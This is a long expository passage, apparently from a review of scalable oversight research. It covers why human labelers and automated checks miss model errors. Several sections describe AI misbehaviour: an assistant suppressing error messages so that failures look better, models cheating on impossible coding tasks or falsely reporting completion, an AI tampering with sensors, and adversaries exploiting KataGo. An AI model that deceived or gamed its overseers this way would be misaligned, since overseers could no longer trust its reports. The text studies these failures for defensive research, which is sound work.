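They began with data from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), an influential experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, longer conversations went with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The original explanation for the experiment's result was that people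 had cross-examined the model and noticed its mistakes, in which case longer conversations might be expected to help.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 percent of the questions, and the model is right on 75 percent of the rest. Together they score 82.5 percent, even though the person hasn't caught any of the model's mistakes. Their advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where people could not have known the answers in advance.

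The first new experiment therefore used subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

According to the extended version of the paper (2025), accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it, which was still below the model's own 75 percent. Participants who had not seen both arguments reached 69 percent, and those who had seen them reached 73. The difference between the groups in overall improvement was not significant, but an exploratory analysis found that reading both arguments helped in the cases where the model was wrong. (Full debates may help more: Rahman and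 colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that they improved both accuracy and calibration.)

In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose false answers are consistent. Wen and colleagues saw false answers become more consistent after training.

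The second experiment was closer to careful labeling. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online without AI tools and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; 36 of the 48 were right. Domain experts had checked the reference answers. Half of the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

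The guidance did not help. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with it and 74 percent without it. Its poor quality may be part of the reason, since experts thought only 39 percent of the suggested questions would lead a layperson toward the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and even more confident after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did convey some information. But confidence in wrong answers still rose, even in a later group of participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

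In their explanations, many participants treated their failure to find evidence against GPT-4's answer as support for it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another said they had followed all the suggested questions, found nothing inconsistent with the AI's answer, and concluded it must be right.

A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so confirming one of them is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a statement checks out 90 percent of the time in a right answer and 80 percent of the time in a wrong one. Someone who starts out 75 percent sure that the answer is right should be 81 percent sure after three statements check out. If they instead double the odds after each statement, they will be 96 percent sure.

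People who weighed the evidence correctly would still grow more confident in some wrong answers, but their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, the measure used in the study) should fall on average over many wrong answers. In the experiment, the average rose. This supports the diagnosis of confirmation bias, but there were only 12 wrong answers, the same ones for everybody, and the websites people found may have been misleading on those points. Also, only ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, too few to isolate the effect of having seen it.

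Those ten averaged 73 percent, about the same as the others. But their scores varied much more, and two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues caution that expert judges or stronger assistance could give different results.

### Looking for wrong labels with a model

Running experiments on labelers is expensive. A cheaper method is to train a model on their labels and look for cases where it confidently contradicts one. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a widely used version, which works as follows:

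1. Train a model on part of the dataset and have it predict the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each category, average the probability that the model gives that category over all the items that carry its label. This average is the category's threshold.
3. If an item has one label but its probability for another category reaches that category's threshold, count it as probably mislabeled.

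Suppose the model gives photos labeled "dog" an average dog probability of 0.9 and photos labeled "cat" an average cat probability of 0.7, and these averages serve as the thresholds. A photo labeled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.75 counts as a probable mistake because 0.75 is above the cat threshold, but a photo labeled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 does not, because 0.75 is below the dog threshold. Using a separate threshold for each category corrects for a model that is overconfident about some of them.

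In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten popular image, text and audio datasets. They showed each flagged item to five Mechanical Turk workers, along with the original label and the model's suggestion, and counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers endorsed it. For very large datasets, they checked a sample of the flagged items.

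Workers confirmed 51 percent of the flags on average. The rate ranged from 15 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90 percent on AudioSet, a set of sound clips. They confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 flags on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but a majority preferred the model's label in only 1,428 of those. In the rest, both labels fit, neither did, or the workers could not agree.

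Someone searching for a classifier's mistakes would start from the same disagreements and assume the classifier was wrong. Here, about half of the flagged disagreements were label errors or too unclear to settle. Anyone who treats a dataset's labels as correct can therefore expect many of the "confident errors" they find to be false alarms.

The method also misses most mistakes. Experts spent over a minute on each of 1,934 ImageNet photos and looked up unfamiliar categories. They found errors in 41 percent of the flagged labels and in 16 percent of a random sample of unflagged ones. The method had flagged only 11 percent of the photos, so about three-quarters of the errors were among the labels it had not flagged. Using the experts' judgments as the truth raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6 percent to nearly 20.

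Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on an item's true category. It can handle labelers who often confuse leopards with jaguars, as long as every leopard is equally likely to be mislabeled. A shared misconception about particular cases breaks this assumption. If labelers call every white dog a cat, the model learns to do the same, and the errors aren't flagged because its predictions match the wrong labels.

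A more capable model may make this worse. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller ranked 34 classifiers on the ImageNet photos whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, which ranked first by the original labels, fell to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. This is probably because larger models fit all the patterns in their data more closely, including the labelers' systematic mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that, on the image dataset CIFAR-10, the method's flags did not match the errors that people recognize very well.

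The same procedure could flag preference pairs where a reward model trained on other pairs strongly favors the rejected response. It would catch slips such as clicking the wrong button, but not a preference for false citations that runs through the whole dataset.

### Telling a person's blind spot from a machine's

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues began with the simpler case, in which only the machine has blind spots and the person is assumed to be right. Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator that has no ambulances. On a real road, the car confidently drives on when it should pull over, because it can't distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without.

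The method treats a situation, as the machine perceives it, as a blind spot if the machine's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. One correction is therefore enough to establish a blind spot, but no number of approvals can rule one out. Demonstrations are less clear than corrections, because when a human driver changes lanes where the car would have stayed in its lane, both actions may be fine. The method estimates how unreliable each kind of feedback is, combines the feedback on each situation, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in situations that nobody has checked.

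The experiments used two games and took the truth from a simulated oracle, which accepted any action whose value was close enough to that of the best possible action. A real driver's judgments aren't guaranteed to be this accurate. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), a follow-up by much of the same team, allowed for human blind spots too, and used estimates of where each partner tends to fail to decide which of them should act. Separating human errors from machine errors requires some record of how actions turn out, which games and simulators provide. Preference labels come with no such record, because choosing the worse of two essays doesn't cause a visible failure such as a crash.

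### Training an adversary against people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for weak points in people. They first trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices in a simple task. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to manipulate this network, which could play far more rounds than any volunteer. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

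In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options. The adversary controlled when each option gave a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. By timing the rewards, it led people to choose its target option about 70 percent of the time. In another task, people had to press a key for one symbol but not for another, and the adversary ordered the symbols to cause more mistakes.

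The second task has clear right and wrong answers because its rules specify when to press. In the first task, the experimenters picked the target, and choosing it was not in itself an error. The first task's result therefore shows that an adversary can steer people's choices, but not that it can cause them to make errors.

The arrangement closely resembles preference training, where the reward model is the imitation and the policy is the adversary. Researchers could search for labelers' blind spots in the same way, by training a policy to win approval for answers known to be wrong and then showing those answers to labelers. This would work only for questions whose right answers were already established, as they were in QuALITY.

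### Weighting labels by confidence

Developers could also ask labelers how sure they are and give confident labels more weight. If labelers err independently and their confidence is accurate, the best weight for a vote is the log-odds that it is right, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one labeler prefers response A with 95 percent confidence and two prefer response B with 60 percent confidence each. The vote for A has a weight of 2.94, and the two votes for B have a combined weight of 0.81. A simple majority would choose B, but the weighted vote chooses A, which has an 89 percent probability of being the better response.

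Now suppose the first labeler is overconfident about this kind of case and is right only 60 percent of the time. All three votes should then count equally, and the probability that A is better is 40 percent. Weighting by stated confidence therefore overturns a majority label that is probably right. A shared misconception does more damage. If five labelers are each 95 percent sure of the same wrong answer, the formula gives odds of about 2.5 million to one in favor of that answer.

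Weighting labels by labelers' confidence can improve a dataset on average and still make its confident errors more influential. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong. Labelers were confident about 740, including 40 of the wrong ones, and hesitant about the other 260, including the remaining 60 wrong ones. Giving each hesitant label a fifth of the weight of a confident one lowers the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 10 percent to 6.6 percent, but raises the confidently wrong labels' share from 4 percent to 5 percent.

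The method therefore suits labelers who know when they are guessing. It would have done little for the judges in the QuALITY experiment, who were certain about more wrong answers after the model was trained. It also would not have helped with the freelancers' wrong answers, which gained weight as people did more research.

Paying labelers by a proper scoring rule can remove deliberate exaggeration, because they earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. For example, a labeler might state the probability that a judgment is right and lose pay in proportion to the square of the gap between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who is 75 percent sure then expects to lose about 19 percent of the maximum penalty by reporting 75 percent, and 25 percent of it by claiming certainty. But the rule works only when the right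 answers are known, and it encourages only honesty, so a labeler who is certain of a false claim will still report being certain.

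## Can the search reach errors that humans cannot recognize?

Every experiment on labelers' errors needed a better source of answers than the labelers, such as domain experts or readers with no time limit. For some errors, no better source exists. Whether a search can find an error therefore depends on what it takes to recognize that error.

| What it takes to recognize the error | Example |
|---|---|
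| A look at the case | A white dog labeled a cat |
| Time, tools or expertise | A faulty program that passes all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27 percent of the full set |
| Later consequences | The luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists thought light traveled through |
| No available test is enough | A fake diamond that looks real to every sensor guarding it |

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses the aether, which physicists widely accepted despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have approved an answer that relied on the aether.

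The diamond example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond with plans too complicated for people to follow. People approve or reject each plan by watching a prediction of what the security camera will show. If a plan swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, the predicted footage can look the same as if the diamond were safe. Extra cameras would expose some of these plans, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even when a plan defeats every sensor.

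An error is unrecognizable if no available human would identify it, even when examining the case with plenty of time and help. The fake diamond meets this definition, and so did belief in the aether until the evidence against it arrived. The faulty program does not, because anyone with the full set of tests can expose it.

### The two-worlds argument

A short argument suggests that a search cannot find unrecognizable errors if it has only human answers to go on:

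1. A search learns what is true only from the oracle's answers.
2. In a shared blind spot, the oracle agrees with the model.
3. Two worlds that differ only in what is true there therefore produce identical answers.
4. So no search that uses those answers alone can tell the two worlds apart.

Suppose a model rates two drugs as safe to take together, and every available doctor agrees. They may be right, or the combination may slowly damage the kidneys without anyone having noticed. Either way, the search starts with the same cases and the same model, so it selects the same first question and gets the same answer. The same is true of every later question until the budget runs out. Choosing questions at random doesn't help, because each possible sequence of questions and answers has the same probability either way. Someone who started out thinking there was a 10 percent chance of hidden harm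 should still think so at the end.

The argument applies however the search picks its questions, whether through bandit algorithms, paid crowd workers or attacks on reward models.

A mistaken oracle can also lead a search away from a real blind spot. The bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues receives a reward whenever the oracle disagrees with the classifier, even if the oracle is wrong. The example below is a calculation, based on assumed error rates, of how this could affect a search of four large groups of equal size.

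In group B, the oracle makes the same errors as the model. In group C, the model is always right, but the oracle contradicts it in 30 percent of cases. The last column shows roughly how an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule would divide 1,000 queries.

| Group | Model's true error rate | Error rate the search observes | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 440 |
| B | 30% | 0% | 60 |
| C | 0% | 30% | 440 |
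| D | 0% | 0% | 60 |

The search records about 132 errors in each of groups A and C, but all those in C are false alarms. In group B, the model answers about 18 of the search's queries wrongly, and the oracle approves its answer every time. Groups B and D look exactly alike to the search, so nothing directs it back to B.

Suppose the developer then retrains the model until it agrees with the oracle everywhere. The model now gets group A right, but it still gets 30 percent of group B wrong and has learned to get 30 percent of group C wrong. The observed error rate across the four groups has fallen from 15 percent to zero, while the true error rate is still 15 percent.

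### Where the argument can fail

The argument doesn't cover a search that uses another source of information, such as contradictions among the model's own answers or a debate between two models. But that information helps only if it differs between the two worlds. A second AI judge that learned from the same doctors would call the drugs safe in both, whereas the results of patients' kidney tests would eventually differ.

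Labelers may also be unsure rather than wrong. If they guess, they will contradict the model about half the time and often disagree with one another, so the developer can see that these cases need an expert. Even misleading cases rarely fool everyone. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators still withheld approval from about a third of the trained model's wrong outputs. A search that records only the majority verdict loses some of this evidence.

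Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how many labels it takes to learn from such weak evidence. The two worlds in this analysis have different true rewards only in a hard region of cases. For a given pair of actions there, labelers choose one of them with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. A developer who knows which cases belong to the region can count the votes there and act on the majority. To reduce the expected loss from γ to η, the number of labels needed is about:

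ln(γ / η) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1, reducing the loss by 90 percent takes about 115 labels. If the region contains 1 percent of all cases, the developer has to look through about 11,500 cases to find 115 in the region. Halving ε quadruples both figures, and with ε = 0 no number of labels is enough, as in the two-worlds argument.

(The paper's definition of ε doesn't quite match its proofs. It has labelers lean toward the better action in one world and away from it in the other. But the better action also switches between the worlds, so labelers would favor the same action equally often in both, and their choices would reveal nothing. The proofs assume that the choices differ.)

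### Labelers who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out a mathematical version of this problem for preference training. An AI assistant carries out a sequence of steps, s, but the labeler sees only an observation, o, such as a log file. The labeler has a belief B(s | o), the probability of each sequence given that log, and values the log at the average value of the sequences that might have produced it:

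value of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

G(s) is the value the labeler would give the sequence if they knew everything that happened. The labeler compares two logs with the Bradley-Terry formula, using these averages as the scores.

In one example, the assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. If the assistant suppresses error messages and the CUDA installation fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers. The labeler below thinks these two explanations are equally likely.

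| What happened after the drivers were installed | True value | Value to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed successfully | 11 | 11 |
| The assistant stopped | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed with a visible error message | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed with the error message suppressed | −5 | −2 |

The labeler values the ambiguous log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Suppressing the message makes a failure look better even though it is worse, so ordinary preference training rewards the assistant for suppressing it. With these values, the incentive disappears only if the labeler is more than five-sixths sure that such a log hides a failure.

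Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also describe the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the assistant makes the result worse in order to make its work look better. For example, it might print a long log that the labeler doesn't want, to prove that an installation succeeded. If the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these problems when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

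A developer might try to correct for the labeler's limited view. Lang and colleagues assume that the developer knows the labeler's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. They prove that the feedback still determines G only up to a constant and any change G′ that satisfies:

Σ B(s | o) · G′(s) = 0 for every observation o

Rewards for individual states must also be able to produce the change. Such a change doesn't alter the labeler's average for any log, so it doesn't alter any comparison. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the *ambiguity*. If the set contains only zero, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

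In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the labeler considers the two equally likely, the feedback fixes only the average of their values:

| Successful installation | True value | Another value that fits all the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages visible | 11 | 1 |
| Error messages suppressed | 11 | 21 |
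| Average | 11 | 11 |

A learning algorithm that settles on the values in the last column will train the assistant to suppress error messages, even though the algorithm perfectly models what the labeler sees and believes.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated labelers on four versions of two small installation tasks. Ordinary preference training chose the wrong policy in all four, while training that accounted for the labeler's limited view chose the best policy in three. In the fourth, a CUDA task with a 50 percent chance of success, the assistant kept suppressing errors. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained. In the task that didn't involve CUDA, the ambiguity disappeared, and knowing the labeler's beliefs was enough to choose the best policy.

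The truth can therefore sometimes be recovered from a partial view, but where ambiguity remains, more data of the same kind can't remove it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about reward learning in general. Even with infinite data, the worst-case error has a minimum that depends on the type of feedback and on what the developer assumes about how people produced it. Other kinds of feedback or stronger assumptions can lower this minimum, but the feedback may be unavailable and the assumptions unrealistic.

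Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't really form beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people judge a few features. In one of its examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The evaluator would give the same ratings whether they hated or liked vulnerabilities, so the inferred reward could favor vulnerable code.

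Adding a fifth block, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, solves this problem. The developer can infer from the evaluator's rating how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, then apply that dislike to the one the evaluator missed. But the developer has to know what the evaluator believed about each block and which features each block really had. The calculation can recover what the evaluator wants, but the missed vulnerability has to be detected some other way. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model might supply the information about features.

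### Extrapolating from recognizable errors

The two-worlds argument assumes that the truth in a blind spot can vary independently of everything the search can check. But in practice, recognizable and unrecognizable errors may have a common cause. If a reward model rewards invented quotations wherever people can check them, it probably also rewards them where people can't. A developer could learn the pattern from the recognizable errors and use it to look for the unrecognizable ones.

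Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this idea for the guarded diamond. The model that predicts the camera footage must have some internal information about tampering, or it couldn't predict what a tampered camera will show. They propose training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using this information. People would train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, hoping it would also answer honestly in situations they can't judge.

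Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight but describe how it could fail. One possible reporter translates the predicting model's internal information into terms that people understand. Another works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Both answer all the training questions correctly, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. When the camera has been secretly altered, only the first reporter reveals it. If the training data contain human mistakes, the second reporter fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter training would produce.

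To trust an extrapolation, a developer needs evidence that success on checkable cases predicts success on uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues add that this relationship must also hold when the system moves from training to real use. Developers can't measure the relationship directly because nobody can judge the uncheckable cases. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, or on research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended.

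Researchers could use the same approach to test extrapolation in a search for confident errors. They would learn patterns from the errors that novices recognize, use them to predict errors that novices miss, and have experts check the predictions. If experts found errors in 30 percent of the predicted cases and 5 percent of randomly chosen ones, the patterns would have carried over. Similar results in many fields would strengthen the case for extrapolating further. But researchers would still have to assume that the patterns extend from errors that experts recognize to errors that nobody recognizes.

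Fixing errors can make that step harder. AISI warns that developers who keep fixing the exploits they notice are likely to leave the harder ones in place. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error, and people can recognize 80 of them. If the developer fixes 72 of those 80, 28 kinds remain, including the 20 that people can't recognize, so the unrecognizable share rises from 20 to 71 percent. Patterns learned from the 80 recognizable kinds may not describe the other 20, especially if people failed to recognize those 20 because they were different.

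### Undetected errors in AI-produced research

Bowkis and colleagues examine what could happen if AI agents took over much of AI safety research. Under the plan they discuss, each generation of agents would help assess the next, ultimately producing an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it. Much of the work involves judgments that people often get wrong, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weak model apply to a stronger one.

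They give four main reasons errors in this research might be harder to detect than those in human research. One is optimization pressure. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human researchers also learn what satisfies reviewers, so the difference is one of degree. The rise in mistaken approvals that Wen and colleagues observed is consistent with this concern, but flaws in their training setup limit how much it shows about ordinary training.

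AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. But some strange mistakes may be easy to notice because they are strange, and once people know about a mistake like this one, a simple program can look for it.

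Some research may rely on arguments that no human can follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts. A developer could avoid this problem by refusing to act on any argument that people can't check, but Bowkis and colleagues think that solutions for AI systems far more capable than people may depend on such arguments.

Finally, AI agents may make similar mistakes because they share training data, training methods and often the same underlying model. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all would be wrong if it were false. Then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent. An assessment based on the ten papers can therefore be far too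 confident even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

Human researchers also share assumptions, as physicists once did about the aether. A developer could use models from several companies to reduce the overlap in the models' assumptions, but this might not remove it. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail the same version of an easy question.

A broader objection is that science usually corrects its mistakes, because later experiments expose errors that the original reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this has worked well in physics, but they doubt that it would work for safety assessments, where the first clear sign of a mistake might be serious harm from the approved system. Their reply is weaker if less serious failures come first, because developers may still have time to learn from them.

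Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current AI errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and others in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29 percent of samples. The false reports were easy to recognize because the testers knew that the tasks were impossible.

The paper does not measure whether AI research contains more undetected errors than human research after the same review. It proposes several experiments that would help. In one, a team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This could show which kinds of error get past reviewers, but only among errors that the first team knows how to create.

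## What can stand in for a judge who knows the answer

A team that plants errors in research papers can score reviewers without a judge who knows the answer, because the team already knows where the errors are. Researchers have tried other substitutes for such a judge, including the result of a game, contradictions among a model's own answers, and arguments between AI systems. By the two-worlds argument, a substitute can reveal a judge's error only if it would give a different result when the judge is wrong than when the judge is right.

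### Planted flaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Some solutions are correct, and experts marked or described the errors in the others. A researcher can withhold these notes, give the solutions to a person or weaker model without the expertise, and see which errors that judge misses.

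Some of the flaws are mistakes that language models made on questions chosen to be hard for them. Experts wrote others themselves, or asked a model to introduce an error and then checked the result. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues instead trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that looked convincing.

Reliable answers are hard to get, even for experts. Recchia and colleagues collected 319 medical samples, but the expert annotators marked only 222 as unambiguous and ready to use. For Lojban, they marked 120 of 192.

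Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural ones a judge has missed. Suppose a judge catches 80 of 100 planted flaws and also finds 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, there were about 50 natural flaws, and 10 remain. But if natural flaws are only half as easy to spot, there were about 100, and 60 remain. The estimate depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble the natural ones.

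How well a reviewer catches flaws can also depend on how rare they are. *Cognitive Science*, another part of UK AISI's research agenda, points out that nearly everything a human auditor sees may be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of flaws when half the samples are flawed may catch a much smaller share when only one in a thousand is.

People can plant only flaws they already know about, such as the hidden objective in the auditing game. Planted flaws can therefore reveal errors that ordinary labelers miss, but only if experts recognize them.

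### Outcomes

In Go, people can tell who won without knowing the best moves. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues used this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) to attack KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. They trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo and let it query that copy to predict its replies. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

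The adversary was not a strong player in general. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo tended to keep rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the ring. KataGo was a stronger judge than any available human, yet it was confidently wrong, and the rules of the game were enough to expose the error. Human experts could then learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

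In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, and none removed the blind spot. Newly trained adversaries won 91 percent of games against a KataGo trained on positions from the attack, 81 percent against one that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78 percent against a program built on a different kind of neural network. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring. As with reward models, training against known attacks did little to stop a new search from succeeding.

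Few tasks have outcomes as clear and easy to collect as those of Go games. A researcher can lose millions of games without harming anyone, but can't give millions of patients bad advice. A single outcome is also weak evidence when chance plays a part. If a mistaken treatment lowers the recovery rate from 80 to 70 percent, most patients who get it still recover. Detecting the difference with 80 percent probability, at the usual significance level, takes about 290 patients per treatment. An essay or a piece of personal advice may have no outcome that anyone could record.

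### Consistency

A judge can also check a model's answers against one another. If a model gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening and a 50 percent chance of not happening, the two add up to 120 percent instead of 100. Without knowing anything about the event, the judge can tell that at least one of them is off by 10 points or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A chess engine gave opposing assessments of two boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record cannot get worse. A model making bail decisions granted one defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. None of these tests required knowing the right assessment, forecast or decision.

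A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and checking for such cycles won't reveal its errors. Tests that rewrite responses, such as the one that exposed the preference for triple spaces, are more useful. An AI judge that compares two responses side by side can also give contradictory verdicts when their order changes.

Consistency can serve as a training signal as well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of examples without any human labels. Their algorithm searches for the labels with the highest value of:

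score = α · Σ log P(label i | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first term, weighted by α, measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can predict each label from the rest. That term alone would favor labeling everything "true", since such labels are perfectly predictable. The second term prevents this where the labels would contradict each other, for example by penalizing labels that make both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true.

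According to AISI's summary, the method nearly matched training on human-supervised labels. It works by bringing out a concept the model already has. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because that preference didn't stand out in the model.

The questions in these experiments were short, and the related questions were easy to list. On a long task, the model has to discover which of its other answers matter. AISI adds that nobody knows whether checking groups of a fixed size is enough to ensure overall consistency. For example, a model might make three claims: the pump or the valve failed, the pump did not fail, and the valve did not fail. Any two can be true together, but not all three, so a program that checked only pairs would miss the contradiction.

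A consistent error passes every check of this kind. A model that has learned a false claim about a drug can repeat it in every wording, draw the conclusions that follow from it and predict all its own answers. Mutual predictability may even be higher for the error than for the truth if the error fits better with what else the model has learned.

### AI critics

An AI critic points out a possible flaw in an answer and leaves the judge to decide whether the flaw is real. This could counter the confirmation bias of labelers who treat not finding a fault as evidence for an answer.

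In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries. People who saw a model's criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws, including some that writers had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. The models were also better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, which suggests that the models could detect flaws they didn't mention.

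McAleese and colleagues moved on to programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), training their critic partly on bugs that people had inserted on purpose. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated as flawless, which makes it one of the few methods to have exposed confident errors in real preference data. But it reported some bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

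A judge can correctly reject a solution without finding its flaw. Suppose a judge recognizes the error in 20 of 50 flawed solutions and flips a coin on the other 30. The judge will reject about 35 of the 50, but about 15 of those rejections will be luck. Recchia and colleagues therefore score the verdict and the explanation separately. A model first labels a solution as flawed or not and then identifies the error, and another model compares its explanation with an expert's. One of their programming tests consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify its error.

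The eight models tested ranged from GPT-4o to o3 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken. Their performance varied enough that the weaker models could judge the stronger ones in later experiments. This helps researchers study oversight, because they can use the expert notes to tell when a strong model has persuaded a weaker one with a false argument.

A critic won't flag an error that it makes itself, and a critic from a different company may make the same error. A person who can't follow the subject also has trouble telling real objections from invented ones, and adding critics produces more of both.

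### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

If a labeler's mistakes are irregular, a capable model trained on the labels may learn what the labeler was aiming at and leave out the mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the role of the fallible human. The small model labels the data, a stronger model trains on those labels, and withheld correct answers show how well it has learned. The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

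PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has a PGR of 0.5.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When they also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers even where those conflicted with the labels, it reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. Results were much worse on the preference data for ChatGPT's reward model, where training typically recovered about 10 percent of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on ground-truth labels.

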